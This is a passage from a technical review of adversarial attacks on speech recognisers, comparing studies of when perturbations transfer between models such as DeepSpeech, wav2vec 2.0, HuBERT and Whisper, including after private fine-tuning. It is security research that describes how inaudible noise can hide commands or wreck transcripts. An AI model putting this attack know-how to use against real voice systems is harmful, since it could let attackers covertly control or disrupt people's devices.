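Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *SoK*. They trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Each model got about 8% of the words wrong. They picked 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on them with 11 target sentences, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". For many recordings they kept several perturbations, from quiet ones that barely produced the target sentence on the source model to loud ones that produced it with high confidence.

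This gave 17,243 adversarial examples. None of them made another model output the target sentence, or even rank it among its ten most probable transcripts. The researchers repeated the test with models that shared the seed as well, and again no examples transferred. The Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop as soon as it reaches the target sentence, so they also tried PGD, which can push the source model further toward the target. They made about 240,000 more examples this way, and none transferred.

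Many of the 17,243 examples are snapshots from successive steps of one attack on one recording, so the experiment was smaller than it looks. The 98 recordings and 11 sentences allow at most 1,078 combinations. If those were independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, which is still very low.

Abdullah and colleagues counted only exact matches, so their result does not show whether the perturbations garbled the transcripts in other ways. Later evidence suggests that they may have. In 2022, Olivier and Raj attacked a recurrent CTC model and tried the perturbations on a Transformer encoder-decoder model, both trained without self-supervised pretraining. The untargeted attack, at 25 dB, raised the Transformer's WER from 4% to 34%. The targeted attack failed completely, and the Transformer's output had a WER of 108% against the target sentence.

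One kind of targeted attack did sometimes transfer in the 2020 experiment. For each recording, Abdullah and colleagues used the source model's second most likely transcript as the target sentence. If the speaker says "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With these targets, 6.5% of the quiet perturbations and 40% of the loud ones transferred. With the third most likely transcript, the figures were 3% and 31%. So even an almost correct target sentence usually fails to transfer with quiet perturbations. Abdullah and colleagues think that loud perturbations do better because they take the recording well past the point at which the source model changes its transcript, so a second model that changes its transcript at a slightly different point is more likely to change it too.

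### How identical training produces different models

Two models trained with the same data, settings and seed can still differ, which Abdullah and colleagues attribute to the graphics processors (GPUs) on which they trained the models. A GPU performs many additions in parallel and combines whichever numbers are ready first, so the order of addition can change from run to run, and rounding can make the result depend on that order. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.0004 to 2.000, the result rounds to 2.000, and subtracting 2.000 leaves 0. If it first subtracts 2.000 from 2.000 and then adds 0.0004, the result is 0.0004. Morin and Willetts (2020) use a similar sum in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* to explain why GPUs give varying results.

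*torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, a documentation page for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, lists the gradient of the CTC loss among the GPU operations that have no reproducible version. DeepSpeech used another framework, TensorFlow, but Morin and Willetts found that training was not reproducible there either. They trained an image classifier 50 times with identical seeds, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 over 50 runs with different seeds.

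Training then amplifies these tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice under fully reproducible conditions, changing only one starting weight in the second run, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.3 points after two, and 10.4 after three. Both models ended up about 90% accurate, although their training had followed different paths.

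In a larger comparison, Summers and Dinneen found that pairs of models with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images, while pairs that differed only through variation in the GPU software disagreed on 10.5%. Sharing a seed therefore makes two models hardly any more alike, which fits the 2020 result of zero transfer whether or not the models shared a seed.

Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it affects image classifiers too, and they share many adversarial examples. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), image classifiers trained with identical seeds gave the same answer for 93.7% of ordinary test images and 73.6% of adversarial ones. Rounding makes any two speech recognisers slightly different, but it does not explain why such small differences were enough to defeat every targeted attack on DeepSpeech.

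### Ten commands hidden in songs

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed the claim that targeted attacks could not transfer. They suspected that the 2020 perturbations were overfitted, meaning they exploited peculiarities of one DeepSpeech model and contained only weak traces of the target sentence. To test this, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with a noise model added to the optimisation, so the perturbation had to keep working when the sound changed slightly. They used two-second clips of songs instead of speech, chose ten everyday commands as target sentences, and saved up to 150 successive versions of each perturbation.

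Five of the ten commands transferred to at least one other recogniser:

| Command | Versions that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Of these, also on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Of these, also on Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

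For the other five, the researchers got fragments at best, such as "bluetooth" for "connect bluetooth". They counted an attempt as successful if the command appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or the commercial service's top five. This criterion is lenient, but the 2020 perturbations had also failed a top-ten test.

Chen and colleagues call the noise moderate. The SNR was between about 4 and 12 dB, and at 5 dB the perturbation has about a third of the energy of the music. Relative to the signal, this noise is much louder than at the 20 dB SNR that Olivier and Raj consider acceptable for speech.

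These results refute the claim that targeted attacks cannot transfer, which takes only one clear success, but they are far too few to show how often such attacks transfer. If the ten commands were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Between versions of DeepSpeech, only three of the ten transferred. The large counts in the table add little evidence, because the 141 recordings for "where is my car" are versions of one perturbation on one song.

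The evidence for overfitting as the cause is weaker still. Chen and colleagues did not report results for the same ten attacks without the noise model, which would have shown its effect directly. They also used music instead of speech, different target models and probably louder noise than in 2020, and any of these could have helped the attacks transfer. In their favour, "open the website" and "turn off the light" failed on the newer versions of DeepSpeech but worked on a commercial service that probably has a very different model. If transfer depended on similarity between models, we would expect the reverse. But perturbations this loud may also contain something close to a faint spoken command, which any good recogniser would pick up.

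Chen and colleagues also noticed that the timing of the letters varied with clip length. Clips of one or two seconds gave alignments closer to normal speech than four-second clips did, and two-second clips gave the best results. CTC accepts even alignments that no speaker could produce. In an extreme case, DeepSpeech could transcribe about 120 milliseconds of sound as "weather". A second model, also trained on normal speech, may be less likely to accept an unnatural alignment, but Chen and colleagues left this idea for future work.

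### Six factors in a recogniser of spoken digits

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a recogniser prevent transfer. They first removed or changed parts of DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% each time. They therefore built a recogniser simple enough for some attacks to transfer. It had about 250,000 weights and recognised only a single spoken digit, from one to nine, in a one-second recording. Like a CTC model, it labelled each frame with a character.

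The researchers trained five copies of a model with the same settings and seed and computed 4,050 perturbations. Each perturbation made its source model output a chosen wrong digit with more than 99% confidence. On average, 42% of the perturbations made another copy output the same wrong digit. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time, trained five new copies and repeated the attack.

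| Change to the set-up | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| none (control) | 42% |
| pictures of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| trainable layers instead of fixed MFCC features | 60% |
| convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| one label for the whole recording instead of one per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

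To test whether the type of input mattered, the researchers flattened each picture into a list of about 16,000 numbers, roughly as long as a one-second recording, and ran it through the same software. Transfer fell from 42% with speech to 19% with pictures, so speech was the easier input to attack. They suggest that flattening moves neighbouring pixels far apart and so changes the features that the model learns. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers, which do not process pictures as sound. The researchers measured 100% transfer on a conventional image network of about the same size.

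**MFCC features.** DeepSpeech takes as input mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of each frame's spectrum computed by a fixed formula. When the researchers replaced them with trainable layers, transfer rose to 60%. They think the formula removes fine spectral detail and so helps the network learn smoother boundaries between outputs. Without MFCCs, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting to the source model. With MFCCs, transfer stayed constant as the number of steps increased.

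**Recurrent layers.** Transfer rose to 88% when a convolutional layer replaced the recurrent one. A recurrent layer carries information forward from earlier frames, so the effect of noise at one moment depends on what came before. The 2020 study had already argued that this dependence makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to consider all time steps at once. The experiment measured the layer's effect but did not test this explanation.

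When the model chose one label for the whole recording, 99% of the attacks transferred. A CTC recogniser labels every frame, so an attack transfers only if the second model gives the intended label for nearly all of them. In the researchers' example, a few wrong frames turn "cccaaatttt" into "hhhaaatttt", which changes "cat" to "hat".

Transfer fell to 19% when the vocabulary grew from nine words to 30. The researchers say that a larger choice of outputs makes any particular one harder to hit. Chance accounts for part of this. A perturbation that pushed the second model to a random wrong word would hit the chosen one one time in eight with nine words, but only one time in 29 with 30. The five copies also agreed less often on clean recordings (87% instead of 92%), though the researchers consider this change too small to explain the fall.

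To test the effect of sequence length, the researchers joined four one-digit recordings, and the attack had to make the model output a chosen four-digit sequence. Only 4% of these attacks transferred. The researchers attribute this, too, to the larger number of possible outputs.

These percentages come from very small models, isolated words and perturbations with no fixed limit on their size, so they cannot be used to predict what would happen in a full-size recogniser. Removing the recurrent layers doubled transfer in the small model, but when the researchers trained full-size models without those layers on LibriSpeech, transfer was still zero. They also changed only one factor at a time, so we do not know how the factors combine.

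Abdullah and colleagues nevertheless expected real recognisers to remain resistant to targeted transfer, because any useful recogniser must have a large vocabulary and handle long sentences. Later that year, Olivier and colleagues transferred whole target sentences between CTC models with self-supervised pretraining.

### Why long target sentences fail

The fall from 42% to 4% is about what multiplication predicts. If each digit transfers with a probability of 0.42, independently of the others, all four transfer with a probability of 0.42⁴, or about 3%. The same calculation shows why whole sentences are so difficult. Suppose that a target sentence has 20 tokens and that each transfers with a probability of 0.9:

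$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

Although nine out of ten tokens transfer, the complete sentence transfers only about 12% of the time. For half of such sentences to transfer, each token would need about a 97% chance of transferring.

A score of zero can therefore hide much partial transfer. "Open the door" has 13 characters, including the spaces. If each character had a two-in-three chance of transferring, the whole command would transfer about 0.5% of the time. In 98 recordings, we would expect this at most once, and quite possibly never.

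Olivier and colleagues tested the idea with a much easier target. They trained five small recognisers on LibriSpeech without pretraining and computed perturbations that only had to add the word "But" at the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of these transferred from one model to another. The precision of the target also matters for image classifiers. In the same researchers' tests, attacks that had to produce only one chosen label transferred more than 30% of the time. When attacks had to put several labels in a chosen order of probability, transfer fell to nearly 10%, which the researchers give as chance level, although the attacks still worked on their source model more than 95% of the time.

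The multiplication assumes that tokens transfer independently, but they probably do not, because neighbouring letters depend on overlapping stretches of sound and some recordings are easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, a perturbation would transfer either completely or not at all, so if each token had a 0.9 probability of transferring, the whole sentence would too. Even if tokens were independent, a modest increase in similarity between two models could greatly increase the share of sentences that transfer. If the probability for each token rose from 0.9 to 0.99, the share for 20-token sentences would rise from 12% to 82%.

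## Why do perturbations transfer between self-supervised CTC models?

Recognisers with self-supervised pretraining seem similar enough for whole target sentences to transfer between them. The first sign came in early 2022, when Olivier and Raj found that targeted attacks partly transferred between two wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder, but failed between their other models. Later that year, Olivier and colleagues transferred target sentences between models that share no weights.

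### Target sentences at 30 decibels

They computed a perturbation for each of 85 LibriSpeech recordings by minimising the sum of the losses of two source models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. A change that lowered one model's loss but raised the other's did little to reduce the sum, so the optimisation favoured changes that lowered both. The average SNR was about 30 dB. Relative to the signal, the noise had at most one-sixtieth of the energy of the commands that Chen and colleagues hid in songs.

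The researchers then tested the perturbed recordings on eight self-supervised CTC models that they had not used as sources. On six of these, the targeted success rate was between 50 and 81%, with the highest rate on the extra-large HuBERT, which is closely related to one of the sources. On the other two, which had been pretrained on different collections of speech, the rate was about 20%. These rates are measured word by word, and two unrelated sentences rarely have the same words in the same order, so even 20% is well above chance. Untargeted success was 100%, which means that practically every transcript had at least as many errors as the recording had words.

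No perturbation transferred in the 2020 experiment with DeepSpeech, which counted only exact matches. The 2022 rates include partial credit when only part of a sentence matches, so the two results are not directly comparable. But an average of 81% would be hard to reach unless many sentences matched completely.

### Attacking a network with parts switched off

Olivier and colleagues also left dropout on while they computed the perturbation. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off once the model is in use. With dropout on, each gradient came from a slightly different version of the source model, so only changes that helped the attack against many of these versions could add up.

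Dropout slows the attack on the source model, because a perturbation that fools the network at one step may fail at the next, when dropout removes different values. Without dropout, the attack reaches the target sentence sooner but fits the perturbation more tightly to one exact network. Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid overfitting by adding a noise model to their attack, which varied the sound rather than the network.

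The evidence that dropout helps is limited. Olivier and colleagues compared the losses with and without it on a single recording, which illustrates the effect but cannot show how much dropout raises the success rate on average. Dropout also cannot be the main reason for the transfer, since their perturbations did not transfer to or from models without pretraining.

### What happens without pretraining

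To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch. These have the same architecture as the pretrained models and learned from the same 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech, but they skipped the self-supervised stage. The researchers used models of both kinds as sources and as targets and measured targeted success by character, for which the chance level is roughly 15 to 20%. (The captions of their tables describe the rows as sources. The column headers and the discussion in the text show that the columns are, and the figures here follow that reading.)

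Perturbations transferred only when both models were pretrained. Those computed on well-trained pretrained models partly succeeded on other pretrained models. When one model was pretrained and the other was trained from scratch, perturbations failed in both directions, with success rates between 2 and 8%. Between two models trained from scratch, the success rate was around 20%, which is no better than chance.

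The Large model trained from scratch got 9.1% of the words wrong on clean speech, whereas a well-tuned model of this kind should get about 3.0% wrong. The attacks may therefore have failed because the model was poor, not because it lacked pretraining. As a control, the researchers added pretrained Base models fine-tuned on only ten hours or one hour of transcribed speech, which got about 11% and nearly 25% of the words wrong. Perturbations from good pretrained models still partly worked on these two, so poor accuracy cannot explain why the models trained from scratch resisted.

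The control is less helpful when the two weakly fine-tuned models are the sources. Their perturbations transferred badly even though both models were pretrained, so a source model apparently has to be accurate as well as pretrained. The models trained from scratch may have been poor sources partly because of their high error rates. Separating the effect of high error rates from that of lacking pretraining would require a from-scratch model with a WER of about 3%.

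The experiment also shows that the newer architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer, though it may still be necessary. Abdullah and colleagues had found that MFCC features and recurrent layers reduce transfer in a small digit recogniser, and wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have neither. But the wav2vec 2.0 models trained from scratch also lack both, and nothing transferred to them. The pretrained models and those trained from scratch had the same vocabulary, sentence lengths and frame-by-frame output, so these factors cannot explain the difference by themselves.

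Training on more speech does not fully explain the transfer either. Some pretrained models in the study were trained only on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, first without transcripts and then with them. The models trained from scratch used the same recordings, yet the pretrained models were still vulnerable to transferred perturbations.

The choice of pretraining recordings may matter more than self-supervised pretraining itself. The two targets with success rates of about 20% were also pretrained with self-supervision, but on other speech. If self-supervised pretraining alone made models alike, we would expect these two to be about as vulnerable as the rest. Part of the similarity may come from the audiobooks used to pretrain most of these models. Two models are too few to separate the effect of the data from other differences, and nobody has tested this by pretraining otherwise identical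 recognisers on separate sets of recordings.

In 2022, Olivier and colleagues called self-supervised learning the main cause of transfer. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2023) called it "a major cause" in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*. The weaker wording fits the evidence better because source accuracy and pretraining data also seem to matter. In addition, a few of the commands that Chen and colleagues hid in songs transferred from a source model without self-supervised pretraining, though with much louder noise.

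### The feature-overlap hypothesis

Olivier and colleagues also suggest why pretraining has this effect. A recogniser relies on features, patterns in the sound that help it tell one transcript from another. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can create or remove them without a listener noticing. A perturbation computed on a source model manipulates the features that model has learned, and it can affect a target model only through those the target has also learned.

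An untargeted attack only has to garble the transcript, so it is enough to disturb some features that both models rely on. A targeted attack has to produce a particular sentence, so the perturbation must push every part of the output towards the right letters. If the target model ignores some of the features involved, the parts of the output that depend on them come out wrong. Targeted transfer would therefore need a large overlap between the features the two models use. This would explain why untargeted success was 100% in the main experiment while targeted success varied from about 20 to 81%.

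The last step of the hypothesis, that pretraining creates the large overlap, is plausible. A model trained only on transcripts can learn just enough features to get the letters right, and two such models may learn different ones. A model that has to predict hidden stretches of speech needs to learn much more about the sound, so two models trained this way have more chances to learn the same features.

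The second half of the 2022 paper supports only part of this argument. The two tests already described, one with image classifiers and one in which small recognisers only had to add the word "But", show that precise targets transfer less well than loose ones, but not that features are the reason. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate tokens leads to the same prediction without any assumption about what the models have learned.

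All five recognisers in the "But" test were trained without pretraining, and the image experiment did not compare pretrained classifiers with others. Olivier and colleagues did not measure which features two recognisers share, or whether pretraining increases the number. The claim that pretraining creates the overlap therefore rests on the ablation it is meant to explain. A direct test would compare the internal vectors or gradients of many pairs of models and check whether the most similar pairs also share the most adversarial examples.

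Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test, although they were studying a different attack. They worked with several source encoders, including HuBERT and Whisper's encoder. Each encoder has its own gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the recording disturbs that encoder most. They scaled the gradients to equal length and used singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, to extract the direction that the gradients have most in common. Then they attacked HuBERT with different parts of the perturbation, all at the same strength, on 30 recordings:

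| Perturbation | WER on HuBERT |
|---|---|
| full attack on all the encoders | 192% |
| shared direction only | 155% |
| what remains without the shared direction | 26% |

Most of the damage came from a direction the encoders share, which fits the idea that speech models are sensitive to the same changes in the sound. But HuBERT was one of the source encoders, so its gradient helped define the shared direction, and the 155% does not measure transfer to an unseen model. The attack was also untargeted and used louder noise, with an SNR of about 16 dB in the main experiments. The result supports the general idea of overlap, but not that pretraining causes the overlap or that the overlap is large enough for whole sentences.

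### Both directions in 2026

Xie and colleagues (2026) tested untargeted transfer between wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large in both directions, with three seconds of noise at 20 dB. They combined four prefix lengths with three delays, for a total of twelve timing settings.

Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% to an average of 11.3% across the twelve settings (range 5.0–19.1%). Perturbations made for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's WER to an average of 8.4% (range 3.9–12.0%). Errors were much rarer than with the 2022 attack, although the noise was louder where it was present. The 2022 noise covered the whole recording, and the attack could adjust it to that recording over many steps. Xie and colleagues' generator has to produce its noise in one pass, before it receives the speech that the noise will cover.

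They also computed a universal perturbation on wav2vec 2.0, a single three-second noise for every recording. It raised HuBERT's WER to 8.5% on average, and the generator did better in ten of the twelve settings. After subtracting the clean error rate, the fixed noise had about 70% of the generator's effect on HuBERT. Most of what transferred therefore did not require noise fitted to the particular sentence. Xie and colleagues conclude that the weakness belongs to this family of models and not to their generator. (Against Whisper-small, neither attack had much effect.)

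Ordinary sensitivity to noise probably doesn't explain the transfer. Xie and colleagues report their white-noise control only for wav2vec 2.0. But when Zhang and colleagues added random noise at about 15 dB to similar recordings of read English, HuBERT's WER rose only from 2.7% to 3.2%.

The gap between 11.3% and 8.4% could be due to chance in the training of the generators, for which Xie and colleagues used one fixed random seed. Wav2vec 2.0 was the better source in eight of the twelve settings, and HuBERT was better in the other four. The average difference is 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.2 if the settings are treated as twelve independent pairs.

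Grouping their results by delay shows where the gap comes from:

| Average WER | Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 | Perturbations made for HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, on the source model | 27.9% | 19.0% |
| No delay, on the other model | 14.7% | 7.5% |
| Delay of 0.5 or 1 second, on the source model | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| Delay of 0.5 or 1 second, on the other model | 9.6% | 8.8% |

With a delay, transfer in the two directions differs by less than a point. Without one, perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 transferred about twice as well as those made for the other model, but they were also much stronger against their own source model. Part of the gap therefore reflects how well the generators learned to attack each source model and is weak evidence of how similar the two models are.

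Attack strength only partly explains transfer. Across all twelve settings, after subtracting the clean error rate, perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 kept about 48% of their effect when applied to HuBERT, while those made for HuBERT kept about 37% when applied to wav2vec 2.0. The universal perturbation kept about 57%, perhaps because noise that has to work on every recording cannot exploit fine details of the source model.

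### Why the better source changed

In 2022 the ranking was the other way round. Targeted perturbations computed on HuBERT Large reached 71.8% character-level success on wav2vec 2.0 Large, and those computed on wav2vec 2.0 reached 49.3% on HuBERT. HuBERT was the best source in that study. Both studies used Large models that had learned from the same big collection of untranscribed audiobooks and then from 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain the reversal. The attacks differed in nearly everything else:

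| | Olivier and colleagues, 2022 | Xie and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | a chosen sentence | any error |
| Method | optimises the noise for each recording | trains a network to generate the noise |
| Knowledge of the speech | the whole recording | the first one to four seconds |
| Noise | about 30 dB, whole recording | 20 dB, three seconds |
| Measure | matching characters | wrong words |
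| Better source | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |

The reversal also depends on reading the columns of the 2022 tables as the source models. If the captions were right, the 71.8% figure would be for perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0, and the two studies would agree. The text of the 2022 paper makes this unlikely, but the direction of transfer is worth checking before citing the figures.

Xie and colleagues think wav2vec 2.0 was the better source because of the models' pretraining objectives. They suggest that wav2vec 2.0's contrastive objective produces frame-level features that simple, flat boundaries can separate, so a perturbation that crosses a boundary in one model will often cross a similar one in another. HuBERT's boundaries may instead follow the peculiarities of the clusters it learns to predict. They say they have no definitive test of this idea.

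The 2022 result counts against it as a general explanation, because HuBERT was the better source there with the same two objectives. The opposite argument, also untested, is just as easy to make. HuBERT's groups correspond roughly to speech sounds, which every recogniser has to distinguish, so perturbations that move a frame from one group to another should transfer well.

Which model is the better source might also depend on the aim of the attack. A model could be a good source for untargeted attacks, which only corrupt the transcript, but a poor one for targeted attacks, which steer it towards a chosen sentence. Alternatively, the generator may have learned more easily from wav2vec 2.0, as the results without a delay suggest. Xie and colleagues also ran an ordinary PGD attack, which optimises the noise for each recording, but they reported its results only on wav2vec 2.0 and did not test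 the perturbations on HuBERT. Running PGD and a targeted attack in both directions, on the same recordings and at the same SNR, would show whether the ranking depends on the aim or on the generator. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to call either model the better source in general.

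## Does a perturbation still work after the model has been fine-tuned?

Many companies fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. An attacker who guesses which public model a company used can create the perturbation on that model. The company's model has the same design and started from the same weights, so the perturbation should transfer more easily than it would between models trained separately.

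The first evidence came from two wav2vec 2.0 Base models in Olivier and Raj's 2022 study that share a pretrained encoder. With untargeted PGD at 25 dB, noise computed on the model fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech raised the WER of the one fine-tuned on 100 hours from 6% to 80%. In the opposite direction, WER rose from under 4% to 84%. Between the 960-hour model and wav2vec 2.0 Large, which share no weights, the same attack raised WER to only 46% in one direction and 37% in the other.

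Targeted attacks also partly transferred. WER against the target sentence was 48% on the 100-hour model and 61% on the 960-hour model, so the models transcribed roughly half and two-fifths of the target words, respectively. Shared weights may not be essential for this transfer, because targeted perturbations from the Large model did about as well on the 960-hour model (63%). The targeted tests used only 100 recordings and three target sentences, and for each recording the researchers picked the target closest in length to the real transcript.

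### Attacking the encoder without a transcript

These two models are siblings, and an attacker may have neither of them. If only the pretrained encoder is public, there is no output layer, and therefore no transcript and no CTC loss to increase. Olivier and Raj used a different objective for this case:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\;\|c(x+\delta)-c(x)\|_2^2$$

Here c(x) stands for the vectors that the encoder's Transformer produces for the recording x. PGD pushes these vectors as far as it can from their clean values, in 500 steps, without using the words of the recording. The researchers computed the noise on the pretrained Base encoder and then played the recordings to seven finished recognisers:

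| Target model | Clean WER | WER at 30 dB | WER at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 6.3% | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 6.3% | 12.9% |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| recurrent, CTC | 6.2% | 7.9% | 23.2% |
| recurrent, encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 6.9% | 23.5% |

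Accuracy collapsed only in the two models fine-tuned from the attacked encoder. The Large model had the same kind of pretraining but got only 10% of the words wrong, so for this attack, shared weights mattered far more than a shared training method. The two recurrent models got noticeably worse at 20 dB, but the study had no random-noise control, so the drop may be due to noise rather than transfer.

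The perturbation also affected the 960-hour model more than the 100-hour model, although the 960-hour model was fine-tuned on almost ten times as much transcribed speech. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but this result is some evidence against the idea that enough fine-tuning protects a model.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, had already tried a similar attack on frozen encoders. They trained a small CTC recogniser on top of a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder. On 100 recordings that the recogniser otherwise transcribed without error, noise computed on the encoder gave a WER of 19.2%, compared with 5.5% for noise computed on HuBERT and 0.5% for Gaussian noise of about the same strength. The attack also cut the accuracy of an intent classifier built on the same encoder from 100% to 56%. An attacker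 therefore doesn't need to know what somebody will build on a public encoder. The 19.2% WER is well below the figures for the fine-tuned descendants, but Wu and colleagues measured noise differently and attacked the average of all the encoder's layers, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

### Twelve fine-tuned recognisers

Nafez and colleagues made the largest measurement of this to motivate a defence. They used four public models: Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3-turbo (a faster version of the largest Whisper), MMS-1B and wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, which covers 53 languages. They fine-tuned each model separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with four passes over about 30 hours of Common Voice recordings, and tested it on about four hours.

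For each test recording, the attack ran 50 steps of PGD on the public base model. This version of PGD adds momentum, so each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones, and it halves the step size when the loss stops rising. The noise was at 27 dB or quieter, and the attack did not use the fine-tuned models. On average, the fine-tuned models' WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

The table shows the WER under attack, first for the base model used to compute the noise and then for the fine-tuned model. The last column is the rise in the fine-tuned model's WER divided by the rise in the base model's, over all three languages. Nafez and colleagues do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their figures.

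| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic | Effect that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 102.0% → 86.2% | 117.2% → 109.9% | 124.9% → 105.1% | 95% |
| MMS-1B | 104.7% → 84.0% | 171.0% → 97.9% | 136.4% → 97.3% | 67% |
| Whisper-medium | 118.1% → 86.7% | 147.9% → 83.6% | 164.2% → 110.0% | 66% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 128.0% → 68.4% | 158.6% → 75.8% | 158.4% → 106.1% | 54% |

Over all twelve pairs, about 68% of the attack's effect remained after fine-tuning. Under attack, the average WER was 136% for the base models and 92.6% for the fine-tuned ones, and a transcript is useless at either level. On Portuguese, the attack added slightly more to the WER of the fine-tuned XLSR model (90 points) than to that of its base model (87 points).

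Some of the loss might only reflect the fine-tuned models producing fewer extra words, but character error rates give much the same result. They average 75.2% on the attacked base models and 48.3% on the fine-tuned ones, so about 64% of the effect remains, and the four models rank in the same order. We don't know why XLSR retained so much more of the effect than Whisper-large-v3-turbo.

Ordinary sensitivity to noise cannot explain these results. Nafez and colleagues did not report results for random noise at 27 dB, but they mixed babble (many people talking at once) into the Polish recordings at 15 dB, which has about 16 times the energy of noise at 27 dB. The babble raised the WER of fine-tuned Whisper-medium from 9.6% to 12.9%, and that of fine-tuned XLSR, the worst affected, from 12.2% to 22.6%. The much quieter adversarial noise raised both WERs above 86%.

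The paper describes the transferred attack as nearly as effective as a white-box attack on the private model. That may be true, but the experiments did not test it directly, because they included no white-box attack on the ordinary fine-tuned models. Compared with the base models' own WER, which is the closest substitute, the attack lost about a third of its effect.

The experiment also covers a rather favourable case for the attacker, because every base model could already transcribe the language before fine-tuning, with a clean WER between 13% and 38%. The XLSR base models must therefore have had an output layer trained on transcripts. Fine-tuning trained these models further on a task they could already do, whereas the descendants in the 2022 encoder attack first had to learn transcription.

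Each figure comes from a single training run, and Nafez and colleagues give no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much. A rise of 76 points, with large increases in all twelve pairs, is too big to come from random variation between training runs. The differences between the four models are less certain.

All the attacks were untargeted, so the evidence that whole target sentences survive fine-tuning still comes from the small 2022 experiment. The fine-tuned models also kept the design of their base, so the 92.6% does not measure transfer between CTC and encoder-decoder models.

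### A thousand hours of Polish

Thirty hours is not much training data, and fine-tuning on more might remove the public model's weaknesses. Nafez and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Whisper-medium and XLSR on 1,000 hours of Polish from ParlaSpeech, a collection of parliamentary recordings. They trained in a single pass and saved a copy of each model after 30 hours and then every 100 hours. They tested every copy on ten hours of held-out speech, with noise computed on the original public model.

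Clean WER improved steadily as the models saw more data, but WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points between 30 and 1,000 hours, to about 82%.

The results with very little data look similar. Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper-medium on Finnish and Vietnamese, using about two and a half hours of recordings for each, which they expanded fourfold by adding altered copies. The transferred attack raised WER from 15.8% to 96.3% in Finnish and from 20.7% to 94.3% in Vietnamese. Calculated as in the table, 71% of the effect survived in Finnish and 56% in Vietnamese, compared with 57 to 75% for Whisper-medium with 30 hours of the other languages.

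Most of the drop in the attack's effectiveness may therefore happen early in fine-tuning. After 30 hours of ParlaSpeech, the WER under attack was about 86 or 87%. That is close to the final figures for Polish on Common Voice, where the attacked base models had WERs of 118% and 102%. This is a guess, because the recordings differ and the study doesn't report WERs for the attacked base models on ParlaSpeech.

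Nafez and colleagues conclude that the weakness is fundamental and does not come from a lack of training data. Their results support the claim about training data well for these two models and this language. They do not show that the weakness is fundamental, because the researchers varied the amount of speech but not how strongly training changed the weights. Several passes over the data, or a higher learning rate, might have changed the weights more.

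### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning barely changes the encoder's lower layers, those nearest the audio input. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) compared each layer of wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning, using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely two sets of vectors match after each is stretched and rotated to fit the other. The upper layers changed most. The usual procedure freezes the convolutional layers at the bottom, so they did not change at all.

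The pretrained top layers seem to be a bad starting point for transcription. When Pasad and colleagues reset the last three of the Base model's twelve Transformer layers to random values before fine-tuning it on ten minutes of speech, the WER fell from 49.0% to 44.1%.

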